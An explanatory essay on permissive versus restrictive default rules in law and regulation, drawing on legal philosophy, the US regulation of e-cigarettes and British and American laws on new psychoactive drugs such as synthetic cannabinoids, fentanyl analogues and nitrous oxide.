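# Permitting or forbidding by default: how laws, engineering rules and communities respond to new technology, and which default suits capable AI

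## What does it mean to permit or to forbid by default?

When something new isn't mentioned in any rule, a system that permits by default allows it, and one that forbids by default prohibits it. Suppose a company invents a thin patch that cools the wearer's skin in hot weather, and no statute anywhere mentions such patches. If a country's trade law is a list of banned goods, the company may start selling the patch at once, because it is not on the list. Selling it would be an offence, for the same reason, in a country whose law is a list of approved goods. Legislators in both countries know equally little about the patch, and the outcomes differ only because the defaults do.

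A rule system has a permissive default if "everything which is not forbidden is allowed", and a restrictive default if "everything which is not allowed is forbidden". Both phrases are legal maxims. Sir John Laws, a senior English judge, applied the first to individual citizens and the second to public bodies, above all the government. Applied this way, both maxims protect the citizen, because she needs no licence to live as she likes and an official who wants to interfere with her must point to a legal power to do so. Article 2 of the Czech constitution contains both maxims in consecutive paragraphs.

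The choice also comes up outside the law. Computer administrators make it when they choose between an allowlist (the only programs that may run) and a denylist (the only programs that may not). Governments face it with new AI models, as do companies deciding what an AI agent (a system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools) may do without asking.

### Two lists and a closure rule

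Let A be the set of all acts that people might perform, F the list of forbidden acts and P the list of approved acts. A permissive system allows A ∖ F, which is every act in A that is not in F, while a restrictive system allows only the acts in P. Each system needs a closure rule, which determines whether an act is allowed when no other rule covers it.

Take a market with five known products:

- A = {soap, kettles, bicycles, fireworks, lead paint}
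- F = {fireworks, lead paint}
- P = {soap, kettles, bicycles}

Here A ∖ F and P contain the same three products, so a shopkeeper could sell the same goods in either country. The cooling patch then becomes the sixth member of A, and neither legislature changes its list. A ∖ F becomes {soap, kettles, bicycles, patches}, while P stays the same. While the lists stay unchanged, each further invention adds one item to what the permissive country allows and one to what the restrictive country forbids.

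If legislators could write down every possible act in advance, the default would be a matter of drafting style, since they could turn any banned list into the matching approved list. They cannot, and Georg Henrik von Wright (1963), in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*, gave the reason. New kinds of act come into existence as human skills develop and institutions change. His example was that nobody could get drunk before people discovered how to distil alcohol. (Beer and wine are far older than distilling, but the point survives the slip.)

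The restrictive maxim needs more careful wording than the permissive one. No rule permits the company to sell the patch, and none permits it to refrain. If everything not permitted is forbidden, then selling and not selling are both offences, and the company breaks the law whatever it does. The permissive maxim avoids this problem because a law can allow both without contradiction. Von Wright concluded that the restrictive maxim can close a system only in a weakened form, for instance one that forbids any act that no rule permits but leaves people free not to perform it. Licensing laws have this form, since they require a licence to act but not to refrain. A restrictive default therefore places a burden on doing the new thing but none on leaving it undone.

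### Weak and strong permission

Calling the patch "allowed" in the permissive country can mean two things. In von Wright's terms, an act has weak permission if no norm forbids it. It has strong permission if the authority has also made it subject to a norm. Roughly, this means that the authority has considered the act and decided to permit it, although the permission may also follow logically from other norms the authority has issued. On this account, weak permission is not itself a norm.

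Strong permission comes in degrees. The weakest is toleration, in which an authority undertakes not to interfere with an act. Toleration becomes a right when the authority also prohibits other people from hindering the act, and a claim when it commands other people to make the act possible. A patch company that relies only on the absence of a ban has none of these. Prosecutors cannot charge it, but the legislature has promised it nothing and would reverse no decision by banning patches next month. Every act on an approved list, by contrast, has strong permission, because someone put it there.

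Some theorists doubt that the distinction makes any practical difference. *Normas permisivas y clausura de los sistemas normativos* concludes that permissive norms, especially closure rules, do have an important role. Ogleznev (2025), in *Interdefinability of Deontic Modalities in Non-Closed Normative Systems*, argues that weak and strong permission can differ wherever a legal system has gaps. One of his examples is the use of AI to reach court decisions. If no norm in a legal system forbids or permits this practice, its status remains undetermined until such a norm appears.

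### Must the law contain a closure rule?

Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether such gaps can exist. Hans Kelsen, author of *Pure Theory of Law*, held that they cannot. *The Uncertain Limits of Law* (Navarro, 2018) gives his argument that if no legal norm prescribes or prohibits certain conduct, the law permits it "negatively", and a judge who recognises this is applying the legal order as a whole even though no single norm fits the case. On Kelsen's view, the permissive default is part of law itself, and nobody has to enact it. Judges sometimes announce that they have found a gap, but Kelsen regarded this as a fiction. *The Gaps in Legal Systems* (Verenich, 2017) quotes him as saying that the judge has an answer but finds it too "absurd and unjust" to apply.

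The Argentine philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin replied in *Normative Systems* (1971) that the permissive maxim has two readings, and that neither supports Kelsen's argument. If "permitted" means weak permission, the maxim means only that whatever is not forbidden is not forbidden, which is true of every legal system but closes no gaps. If "permitted" means strong permission, the maxim is true only if a norm permits everything that is not forbidden, and whether such a norm exists depends on the legal system.

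Joseph Raz, another leading legal philosopher, reached Kelsen's conclusion by a different argument. He took closure rules to be "analytic truths", so that a court which finds no law supporting a claim must decide for the other side. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, objects that a tautology cannot decide a lawsuit. Suppose that the patch blisters somebody's skin and she sues for an injury that no statute mentions. The fact that no rule forbade the sale does not settle whether the company must pay. If judges have a duty to reject such claims, somebody must have established it. Criminal law usually does establish such a duty, through the principle that there is no crime without a law. Article 19 of Argentina's constitution goes further and expressly permits everything that the law does not prohibit. Enacting a rule of this sort gives strong permission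 to every act that nobody has yet thought of.

According to *Mind the (Legal) Gap*, Ruiz Manero and Bayón have more recently defended the maxim by reinterpreting it as a belief most contemporary lawyers share, that the norms telling judges how to decide are always complete, even where the norms about conduct are not. That may well describe how courts work, but judges who must decide every case can still decide some against the innovator, so the belief does not by itself restore the automatic permissive default. For comparing defaults, Alchourrón and Bulygin have the better argument, since legislators can write, leave out or replace a closure rule.

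The legal philosopher Tony Honoré thought that gap-filling rules would make a legal system complete but inflexible. Navarro doubts that it would be inflexible, since judges who dislike an answer have ways of changing the law or, as Kelsen noticed, of pretending that it has a gap.

The choice of closure rule does not neatly follow national character. An old joke has it that in England everything not forbidden is allowed, while in Germany everything not allowed is forbidden. Verenich similarly reports that the restrictive maxim is an important feature of continental systems oriented towards German law. Yet the Czech constitution lets every citizen do what the law does not forbid, and Article 2(1) of the German constitution protects a general freedom to act, which the Federal Constitutional Court applied in a case about riding horses in the forest.

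### Two kinds of error, and what happens when the authority does nothing

The default also determines which mistake a rule system makes about something nobody has examined. A false acceptance occurs when a harmful thing gets into use. A false rejection occurs when an authority, or a rule that applies automatically, refuses or delays a beneficial thing. Either system can make both mistakes through careless listing. For example, a permissive country can ban something useful, and a restrictive one can approve something dangerous. But when a thing is on no list, the permissive country can only make a false acceptance and the restrictive country can only make a false rejection. Without either country acting, the one with the banned list makes a false acceptance if the patch burns skin, and the one with the approved list makes a false rejection if the patch would have kept elderly people alive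 through a heatwave. Much of the disagreement between supporters of the precautionary principle, who want caution before proof of harm, and supporters of "permissionless innovation", who want people free to try new things without asking, is about which of these mistakes is worse.

Regimes that make people ask first also need a silence rule, which states what happens if the authority does not answer within the time allowed. Suppose the company applies for approval of its patch, and the agency has 90 days to answer but does not. Under one version of the rule, the company may begin selling on day 91, while under the other it must wait until the agency answers, however long that takes.

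The silence rule and the closure rule are easy to confuse because both concern silence. A closure rule covers acts that the rules do not mention, while a silence rule covers applications that officials have received but not decided. A country may set opposite defaults in the two, forbidding every unapproved product but approving any application the agency fails to decide. An overworked agency will then let through many products whose applications nobody has read. If silence meant refusal instead, the same backlog would keep those products off the market.

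### Default and strictness

A permissive default is often the more lenient one, but the default only determines whether an unlisted thing starts out allowed or forbidden. A system's strictness is how much it leaves people free to do overall, which depends on how long its lists are and how hard they are to change.

The six products show that a country that forbids by default can be a much easier place to do business than one that permits by default. If the permissive country extends its banned list to fireworks, lead paint, kettles and bicycles, its shops may sell only soap and cooling patches. If the restrictive country approves all five of the old products, its shops may sell those straight away. If its agency also approves new products within an afternoon for anybody who fills in a form, the shops may sell cooling patches by the evening of the day the company files.

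The wording of the lists matters as much as their length, because real lists contain categories as well as single items. If the permissive country bans "any article that alters body temperature", the ban covers the cooling patch even though its drafters never imagined one. With enough entries that broad, a permissive system treats most new things as a restrictive system would. Broad entries on an approved list, such as "articles for personal comfort", make a restrictive system more permissive. A closure rule applies only when the lists are silent, and people can argue about whether they are. Raz, as Navarro reports, distinguished silence from cases in which the law speaks "with an uncertain voice", because its terms are vague, or with several voices, because its reasons conflict. The default doesn't settle those cases, so a judge has to choose.

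### One default inside another

Almost all large rule systems use both defaults. Market economies usually permit by default but make exceptions for certain kinds of acts, such as selling medicines or flying an airliner, which are forbidden unless approved. People may do anything else that the rules don't specifically forbid.

One default can apply within another. The rule against driving on a public road without a licence is restrictive, but a licensed driver may go anywhere that no sign or statute forbids. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government changed the default for ordinary life from permitting to forbidding. Matt Hancock, then Health Secretary, reportedly advised the Prime Minister to tell people that they could do nothing unless the law explicitly allowed it, and reportedly knew that this reversed British tradition.

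Some public bodies fall on the permissive side of Laws's line. English local authorities had only the powers that statutes gave them until the Localism Act 2011 granted them a "general power of competence". In 2000 an English court found that the Department of Health had acted lawfully in keeping an unpublished database that childcare employers consulted, although no statute authorised it.

In a mixed system, what happens to a new thing depends largely on where the boundary of D lies. If officials class the cooling patch as clothing, the company can ship it immediately. If they class it as a medical device, and medical devices belong to D, the company must first seek approval under whatever tests, fees and silence rule apply, even though the patch and its risk to the wearer are the same.

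## What happens to a new thing under each default, and how long does it take?

The United States first permitted electronic cigarettes by default and later forbade them by default. They have been on sale there since 2007, according to Associated Press' *FDA announces its first OK of fruit-flavored e-cigarettes for adults* (2026), and for nine years companies sold them without approval. In 2016 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and tobacco, brought them under a law that bars new tobacco products from sale until the agency authorises them. Millions of e-cigarette products were already on the market by then, according to *Tobacco Products*, a September 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

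### New, or a version of something old?

Before either default can apply, somebody has to decide what kind of thing the new product is. A cooling patch, for example, could count as clothing or as a medical device. Under a restrictive default, officials also ask whether the new product is close enough to an approved one to qualify for a shorter approval process.

A seller benefits from claiming that her product is new where unlisted things are legal, because a ban on the old product then doesn't cover it. Where unlisted things are illegal, she benefits from saying that it is only a version of something already approved, or that it belongs to a category that nobody regulates.

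The FDA first classified e-cigarettes as unapproved drug-delivery devices, so their makers would have had to prove them safe and effective before selling them. An importer sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the same devices were tobacco products if sold without medical claims. The FDA had not yet extended its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes, so companies were free to keep selling them for another six years.

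Computers raised similar questions. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, recalls lawyers asking whether a court could admit a printout as evidence, and whether software was tangible property and therefore liable to sales tax. Leenes (2026), in *Regulating the new*, a textbook on technology regulation, points out that people who think only of "e-commerce" may not notice that older laws on distance selling already cover it. He adds that some apparent gaps arise because companies that want different rules carefully misdescribe what they do. Ride-hailing firms such as Uber, for example, asked for new regulation but wanted rules that suited them.

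### When the product goes on sale first

Under a permissive default, the seller can release a product without waiting for approval. Customers get the benefits from the day of release but also bear the risk, usually without knowing how large it is. If the product harms them, how long it takes someone to notice depends on the kind of harm. A cooling patch that burns skin within the hour will send people to their doctors in its first week. If the patch instead causes a rare cancer after twenty years, no single doctor will see enough cases to suspect the patch.

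Somebody then has to prove that the patch caused the harm, by comparing its users with similar people who did not use it. The patch stays on sale during the research, so its users remain at risk while anyone who wants a ban waits for the results.

Making the rule takes even longer. Congress passed its tobacco law in 2009, and the FDA extended it to e-cigarettes in 2016. The agency relaxed its demands in 2017 to ease the backlog, according to a lawsuit against it by the tobacco company Altria (2026), but a federal court struck down the change in 2019. According to *The Food and Drug Administration Needs To Improve the Premarket Tobacco Application*, an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), the court ordered the FDA to require applications for all the new products its rule covered. The deadline was September 2020, thirteen years after the first sales and a year after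 teenage vaping surged.

Enforcement also failed to remove unauthorised e-cigarettes from sale. More than 6,000 e-cigarette products were available in the United States in June 2024, and GAO reports that most had no authorisation. Most American teenagers who vape use illegal fruit and candy flavours, typically in cheap disposable devices from China, according to the Associated Press.

When a rule does restrict sellers, it gives them a reason to switch to products it doesn't cover. The tobacco law originally covered nicotine from tobacco but not nicotine made in a laboratory, a gap Congress closed in 2022. Manufacturers then switched to 6-methylnicotine, which differs from nicotine by one small chemical group, according to blue News' *Worse than nicotine*. The article also describes a 2025 laboratory study in which vapour containing the substitute damaged human bronchial cells more than ordinary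 nicotine vapour did. Whether the substitute does more harm to people is still unproven, but users are already inhaling it.

Bennett Moses distinguishes technologies such as railways, which nobody invented to get round the law, from tax loopholes, which lawyers design to do so. 6-methylnicotine looks much more like a loophole. Tobacco Reporter's *Former Top Cop Warns of Chinese Exploiting Vape Loophole* (2026) describes products that keep similar branding, packaging and flavours while some of their makers claim to be outside the FDA's authority. These companies tell regulators that the product is new while marketing it to customers as a familiar one. Each substitution restarts the process from release, and users bear the risk of a chemical that scientists have studied less than the one it replaced.

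### When approval comes first

A restrictive default moves the waiting to the seller and to the people who would have bought the product. The company begins by paying for tests, during which the risk falls on a small number of volunteers. It then applies, and joins a queue. Koplow (2026), in *CTP Acting Director Statement*, sets out the FDA's three stages of review for tobacco products:

1. Acceptance, in which officials check that the application is complete enough to consider.
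2. Filing, in which they check that it contains enough information for scientists to assess.
3. Scientific review, in which they decide whether selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health".

Koplow, the acting head of the FDA's tobacco centre, acknowledges that applicants once waited months or years to learn whether they had passed the acceptance check. GAO calculated that the FDA took an average of 507 days to complete a review between 2018 and 2025. The law sets a target of 180 days for scientific review, but the FDA's data system doesn't track the steps needed to tell whether staff meet it. Such averages also make the agency look faster than it is, because they leave out unfinished applications. Applications still pending at the end of 2025 had already waited an average of 1,266 days, according to Tobacco Reporter's *GAO Finds FDA Holding 130K Tobacco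 Applications to End 2025* (2026).

During this time the company loses sales and the public goes without any benefit from the product. Delays to e-cigarettes put smokers who might have switched at risk. R Street Institute's *The Public Health Cost of FDA's Tobacco Review Delays* (2026), a commentary that favours faster review, argues that avoidable delays lead to deaths when they prolong smoking. Health groups respond that flavoured products attract teenagers who did not smoke.

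Approval may depend on restrictions on how people use the product. When the FDA first authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, in May 2026, it cited an age lock the manufacturer had built in. The device works only when connected by Bluetooth to the phone of a user who has verified their age with government ID. A refusal can also be reversed. The FDA rejected Juul's application in 2022, reviewed it again after court action and then authorised the product, CSP Daily News reports.

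After approval, users still carry the remaining risk, but officials have examined it. Approval covers only the version they assessed. A maker who wants to fit a safer battery must go back to the agency, and customers keep the old battery in the meantime. Koplow says his centre is working on a faster review for certain changes to authorised products, including improvements in electronics. Illegal sellers can make such changes immediately, so strict rules on re-approval can make lawful products look out of date next to illegal ones.

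### The arithmetic of the queue

Suppose that 100 new products appear each year and the authority can decide on 40 of them. The backlog then grows by 60 a year and reaches 300 after five years. If the authority takes applications in order, a product that joins the queue at that point will wait seven and a half years for a decision. Each further year adds eighteen months to the wait for a new product.

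The authority works at the same speed under either default, so it leaves the same 300 products unexamined, which are in use in the permissive country and blocked in the restrictive one. If one in ten is harmful, the permissive country has 30 harmful products and 270 good ones on sale, while the restrictive country has blocked them all. These counts don't settle which country is better off, since one of the 30 might do more damage than all 270 do good.

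Extra staff reduce the backlog only slowly. If the authority raises its output to 100 decisions a year, the queue stops growing but stays at 300. At 120 a year, the authority needs fifteen years to clear it.

The permissive authority has one advantage because it can use complaints to choose what to examine. The restrictive authority receives no complaints about products nobody has used, but it can make applicants produce data before it decides. Sellers in the permissive country may have no reason to collect that data.

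Real queues are less regular. The FDA received just over a thousand tobacco applications in 2018 and 2019 and more than 25 million in 2020 and 2021, by GAO's count. A single company applied for over 17 million products, according to a note in the FDA's statistics. By the end of 2025 the agency had completed about 26.5 million reviews and had almost 132,000 left. According to an earlier tally by CSP Daily News, it had authorised 23 e-cigarette products and rejected applications for millions, many of them without a full scientific review. An authority can shorten its queue by refusing more applications, so a high rate of decisions is poor evidence that good products are approved quickly.

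Many of these products were already on sale when their makers applied for permission to keep selling them, and the FDA could not remove them all while it reviewed the applications. American law forbade new e-cigarettes by default, but for years it largely had the effect of permitting them.

### Does law always lag behind technology?

Gary Marchant, a law professor, used the term "pacing problem" in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) for technology's tendency to change faster than governance and regulation. David Collingridge described a related difficulty, called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is plain, the economy and society depend so much on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

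The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem are different problems. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 2007 it would still not have known whether e-cigarettes would mainly help smokers to quit or mainly attract schoolchildren. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the libertarian blog Technology Liberation Front, treats the dilemma as more or less the pacing problem restated, with an implied argument for early control. Its complaint that people who call for early control seldom offer a detailed plan is more persuasive, because such a plan is hard to write when the effects are unknown.

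Neither default avoids the dilemma. A restrictive default makes a new product easier to control, because nobody depends on it yet, and the required tests supply some of the missing knowledge. But a trial on a few hundred adults can't show how teenagers will use the product once corner shops sell it. Under a permissive default, regulators can see how teenagers use it, but by then the product has supporters and is harder to control. For example, as a presidential candidate, Donald Trump promised to "save" vaping and won the backing of e-cigarette companies, shop owners and enthusiasts.

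The pacing problem depends heavily on the default. Slow lawmaking leaves a technology uncontrolled if new things are legal until somebody acts, but holds it back if they are illegal until somebody acts.

It is also untrue that law always lags. Bennett Moses objects to the picture of a race, which treats law and technology as though each had reached some measurable stage of progress. Nobody needed a law on vehicles that run on fixed tracks before there were railways. In her account, a new technology can cause four kinds of legal problem:

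- It may need a special law of its own.
- It may be unclear how existing rules apply to it.
- Existing rules may cover too much or too little.
- A rule may rest on an assumption that no longer holds.

Some inventions, such as her example of the electric can opener, cause none of these. Leenes likewise notes that the law of contract and of civil wrongs has coped with major changes in society since Roman times. Legislators can even act before a technology is used, as they did when they banned human reproductive cloning to prevent a harm before anybody was known to have cloned a person.

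Emergency powers are the clearest counterexample. On 23 March 2020 the British Prime Minister told people to stay at home because of Covid-19, and three days later regulations made it an offence in England to leave home without a reasonable excuse. Ministers could act quickly because the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 already gave them a general power to make such rules, and the regulations took effect before either House of Parliament had voted on them. Much of the delay in ordinary lawmaking comes from getting people to agree, and Parliament had agreed in advance to let ministers decide. The drawback is that very few people check a rule before it binds everyone. Emergency powers also don't solve Collingridge's problem, because somebody must first recognise that there is an emergency.

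### Ways to shorten each path

Under a permissive default, the main aim is to shorten the time between the first signs of harm and control. A temporary ban, which several countries have used for new drugs, takes a product off the market while researchers gather evidence. The seller has to wait for the proof, and users no longer bear the risk in the meantime. A class-wide rule bans a whole family of products, so a seller can't escape it by making a small change. The Trump administration's budget proposal for 2027 would similarly widen tobacco law's definition of nicotine to include its analogues, which would bring 6-methylnicotine under FDA control. Such broad rules inevitably cover things nobody has examined, some of which may be useful.

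A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This lets legislators act early on thin evidence, because a mistaken rule will lapse if they do nothing, whereas an ordinary statute stays in force until somebody repeals it. The English stay-at-home regulations had a limit of six months. Sunset clauses work less well when legislators renew rules as a formality or make temporary ones permanent. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, its response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

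Under a restrictive default, a regulatory sandbox lets a company try an unapproved product on real customers while the authority watches. The authority usually limits the number of customers and the length of the trial, and may relax particular rules while it runs. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial firms in 2016. A sandbox is probably the most direct answer to Collingridge's dilemma, since officials learn from actual use before many people depend on the product. It will still miss harms that take years to appear or that arise only when millions of people use something at once, and it gives the companies admitted a head start over their rivals.

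Provisional approval lets a product go on general sale on partial evidence if its maker keeps testing it. Early users accept more risk in return for earlier access, and their protection depends on the authority's willingness to withdraw the product if later results are bad. Sometimes better administration is enough to shorten the wait. In a pilot scheme for nicotine pouches, the FDA issued its first six authorisations three months after scientific review began, and Koplow attributes part of the time saved to asking applicants for missing information during the review.

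Under deemed approval, an application counts as approved if officials do not answer it by the deadline. In the queue of 100 products a year, a 90-day limit would let 60 products onto the market unexamined every year, as a permissive default would, but three months later. Officials could prevent this by refusing any application they had no time to read, but that would bring back the false rejections the rule was meant to avoid.

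American tobacco law has no such rule for e-cigarettes, so a product remains illegal even when the FDA's decision on its application is overdue. In May 2026, however, the FDA published guidance that gives lower enforcement priority to products whose applications it has accepted and filed. According to National Law Review, this appears to exclude applications from before November 2021, when the current filing rules took effect, even if they are still pending. The guidance made it easier to sell more unauthorised products and surprised senior officials in the FDA's tobacco centre, according to Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). A company that relies on the guidance can sell its product with less fear of prosecution, but its only protection is the FDA's choice not to enforce the law.

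## What happened when drug laws changed their default for new substances?

New psychoactive substances are mostly synthetic drugs that imitate cannabis, ecstasy, heroin and other banned drugs but differ from them chemically. British shops sold them openly as "legal highs" until 2016. They are the closest thing to a test of the two defaults, because a chemist can alter a molecule much faster than a legislature can ban it, and two countries responded by changing the default. Britain banned the supply of any psychoactive substance that was not exempt. New Zealand also banned sales but offered to approve products whose makers could show they were low-risk.

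### Listing drugs by name

Britain's main drug law, the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, lists the drugs it controls. Before ministers add a drug, an expert panel, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), assesses how harmful it is. In *Chapman & Ors, R v* (2017), a case about laughing gas, the Court of Appeal called this process "cumbersome" and thought it encouraged makers of synthetic drugs to develop new ones, or slightly change old ones, to stay ahead of the law.

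Synthetic cannabinoids, which act on the same brain receptors as cannabis, followed this pattern. Britain controlled a first generation of them in 2009 and a second in 2013. By May 2016, a third generation was among the most widely used new drugs in the country, according to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018). Ministers added it to the list of controlled drugs that December.

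Prosecutors sometimes use a law meant for something else when a drug is unlisted. In Germany they charged two sellers of synthetic cannabinoids with selling unauthorised medicines, and courts sent both to prison. The European Union's Court of Justice then ruled that the products were not medicines, because a medicine has to benefit health and people took these products only to get intoxicated. The judges did not think it mattered that the sellers would escape German criminal law as a result.

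### Listing whole families of drugs

A class-wide ban can use a generic definition, which sets out a core structure and the changes a chemist might make to it. Britain used one for the third generation of cannabinoids, and the drafters had to exempt several compounds with legitimate medical uses.

Under the analogue law that the US Congress passed in 1986, an unlisted substance meant for human consumption counts as a banned drug if it is substantially similar to a listed one in structure and effect. The law therefore covers molecules that no drafter has described, but sellers have no list of them to check beforehand. Prosecutors have to prove the similarity in each case, and chemists can disagree about how similar two molecules are.

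British ministers can also make a temporary class drug order, which bans the import, production and supply of a drug for 12 months while the ACMD gathers evidence. Possession stays legal. Some evidence suggests that these orders help. Researchers at an Edinburgh hospital found that admissions involving new drugs had already fallen to a low level before the 2016 ban. They attributed the fall to a temporary order on one stimulant in April 2015 and a campaign against the shops that October.

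Fentanyl is a powerful synthetic opioid. The US Drug Enforcement Administration first banned "fentanyl-related substances" as a class through a temporary order. Congress extended the order in February 2020 and several times afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*. In July 2025, Congress made the ban permanent with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act*.

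The Act defines the class by the changes a chemist could make to fentanyl. One clause, for example, covers replacing a particular ring of atoms with any other single aromatic ring. The number of molecules covered multiplies with each place where changes are allowed. If a molecule had five places where a chemist could choose among ten chemical groups, one definition would cover 10⁵, or 100,000, molecules, including many that nobody had ever made. Filter's *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law* objects that the Act puts all fentanyl-related substances in the most restricted category, even though some are weaker than fentanyl. Officials can still move a particular substance out of the class by listing it separately.

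The fentanyl definition is broad, but it doesn't cover nitazenes, because these potent synthetic opioids belong to a different chemical family. Nitazenes were among the seven new synthetic opioids that European countries reported in 2025, according to the European Union Drugs Agency's *New health risks for Europeans in a fast-moving drug market*.

### Britain bans an effect

The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines substances by their effects instead of their chemistry. It applies to any substance that can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Alcohol, nicotine, tobacco, caffeine, food and medicines are exempt, as are drugs already controlled under the 1971 Act. Making, importing or supplying any other such substance for people to take for its psychoactive effects carries up to seven years in prison. Possession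 for personal use is an offence only in prisons and other custodial institutions.

For this one kind of product, the Act replaced a permissive default with a restrictive one. It has no procedure for the maker of a new drug to seek approval, however safe the drug is. Ministers can add exemptions, but they must first consult the ACMD and win a vote in each House of Parliament. By November 2018 they had never changed the list of exemptions.

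The new ban also made temporary orders less attractive. In December 2016 the ACMD recommended them for several drugs, including etizolam, a sedative similar to Valium. The minister refused, because the orders would have taken the drugs out of the 2016 Act and made it legal to possess them in prison. Britain put etizolam under permanent control in June 2017.

### Can a court test for an effect?

Critics of the Act said its definition was too vague to enforce. Read literally, it might cover flowers, perfume and church incense. The offences are narrower and exclude a florist's ordinary sales, because prosecutors must show that the defendant meant people to consume the substance for its psychoactive effects.

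Proving the effect is harder with a drug nobody has studied. A forensic laboratory first has to match the sample to a reference substance. If government scientists have already tested that compound in the laboratory, they supply the results and an expert statement. If not, the police must decide whether to pursue the case once somebody has commissioned the tests. Police and prosecutors in England and Wales dropped 42% of the offences recorded by the end of 2017 because of difficulties with the evidence or because a prosecution was not in the public interest. The Home Office does not separate the two reasons, so it is unclear how often proof was the problem.

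The most serious trouble in court involved nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which chemists have known since 1772. It is an anaesthetic, a propellant for whipped cream and a popular recreational drug that people usually inhale from balloons. In August 2017, judges at Southwark and Taunton Crown Courts ruled that it was a medicine and therefore exempt from the Act, and the defendants went free, as Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion* reports. Some commentators concluded that the Act was unworkable. Head of Legal's *Laughing gas and the Psychoactive Substances Act* (2017), a lawyer's commentary, asked whether the two judges had got the law wrong.

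The Court of Appeal decided that autumn that the gas was not exempt in cases like these. Four people convicted of intending to supply it had asked for permission to appeal. One of them, Sonny Chapman, had 13,800 canisters in a storage unit, and the prosecution had to disprove his claim that they were for whipping cream in his catering business. The judges relied on the European ruling about synthetic cannabinoids. Because a medicine must benefit health, canisters made for caterers and sold to partygoers were not medicines, even though the same gas is a medicine when used in a maternity ward. The European ruling had helped sellers in Germany, but it counted against sellers in England because they would have had a defence if the gas were a medicine.

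The applicants also tried to reopen the question of whether nitrous oxide is psychoactive. David Nutt, a professor of neuropsychopharmacology at Imperial College London, argued that only a brain-imaging study of human volunteers could prove a direct effect on the brain. The judges refused to hear his evidence. They noted that the Act doesn't distinguish direct from indirect effects, and that a criminal court doesn't need the standard of proof that would satisfy a purist scientist. The Court of Appeal confirmed in *R v Rochester* (2018) that nitrous oxide can produce a psychoactive effect.

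The definition survived these challenges, but nitrous oxide is an easy case because doctors have used its effects for more than a century. A weak or unfamiliar compound would be a harder test. Nitrous oxide has since joined the older list as a Class C drug under the 1971 Act and is now illegal to possess, according to North London NHS Foundation Trust's *Nitrous Oxide*. The ACMD had advised in 2015 that it was not harmful enough to include.

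### What changed after the British ban

Parliament required the Home Office to review the Act after 30 months. Its researchers compared evidence from before and after May 2016 at each step in the expected chain of effects, from enforcement to availability, use and harm. They had no control group, because the ban applied to the whole country at once.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 16–59 in England and Wales who used new drugs in the past year (2015/16, 2016/17) | 0.7% | 0.4% |
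| Same, aged 16–24 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Users who last got them from a shop | 25% | 13% |
| Users who last got them from a stranger | 2% | 8% |
| Scottish prisoners who had used them in prison (2015, 2017) | 11% | 18% |
| Deaths involving them, England and Wales (years to April 2016, April 2017) | 42 | 30 |
| Deaths involving them, Scotland (same years) | 125 | 304 |

The ban succeeded most clearly in the shops. Within six months, police forces counted 31 shops that had closed and 332 that had stopped selling the drugs. Many owners did not wait for the law, and one officer said that 14 of the 24 shops in his area had shut before the police could deliver a warning letter. The National Crime Agency had identified 104 British websites as likely sellers. By August 2017 it counted only three still active, apart from 17 that had said they were moving to other EU countries.

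Street dealers took over part of the trade. In Manchester they appeared almost immediately, often near the shops that had stopped selling. Survey figures on where people got their drugs also suggest this shift, but the two years are not strictly comparable because interviewers had begun asking about nitrous oxide in the same question.

Use fell among adults but did not change significantly among schoolchildren, and nitrous oxide was about as popular as it had been in 2013/14. The evidence on homeless people was mixed. The adult figures come from a household survey, which largely misses homeless people and prisoners, the groups in which synthetic cannabinoids did much of their damage.

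Deaths in England and Wales were too few for one year's fall to be strong evidence. The Scottish increase is harder to dismiss. Etizolam was involved in 100 of the earlier deaths and 259 of the later ones. The rise came in the Act's first year, when the Act already banned supplying etizolam but ministers had not yet added it to the older list. Most of the people who died had also taken other drugs, such as heroin or methadone, so these figures do not isolate etizolam's effect.

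The Home Office thought the Act had probably caused the fall in adult use, since overall drug use had not fallen and people did not seem to be hiding their use from interviewers. It was less sure that the Act had caused the other changes, because other laws had been closing shops since 2015 and doctors' calls to the poisons service about new drugs were already falling. Those calls fell from 669 to 464 in the year before the Act, then to 143 in the year after it. The third generation of cannabinoids moved to the older list after seven months, which made later comparisons harder. Nobody could know which drugs ministers would have listed one by one if the Act had not passed. The researchers also could not measure how many users had switched to other drugs, so they could not tell whether the Act had reduced drug use or drug harm overall.

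Ministers had also promised to end the "cat and mouse" game of banned drugs and slightly altered replacements. Government laboratories identified eight new drugs in Britain in 2016/17, as many as the year before and twice as many as in each of the three years before that. These are small numbers from a changing set of samples. A Welsh testing service found 73 different new drugs in the year after the ban, down from 128 the year before. The Home Office suggested that makers still had a reason to avoid the 1971 Act because its penalties are heavier. In 2017 the average prison sentence for possession with intent to supply was 10 months under the new Act, while average sentences for supply offences under the old one ranged from 15 to 45 months, depending on the class of drug. Makers also sell worldwide, so a British ban does little to change which drugs are worth inventing.

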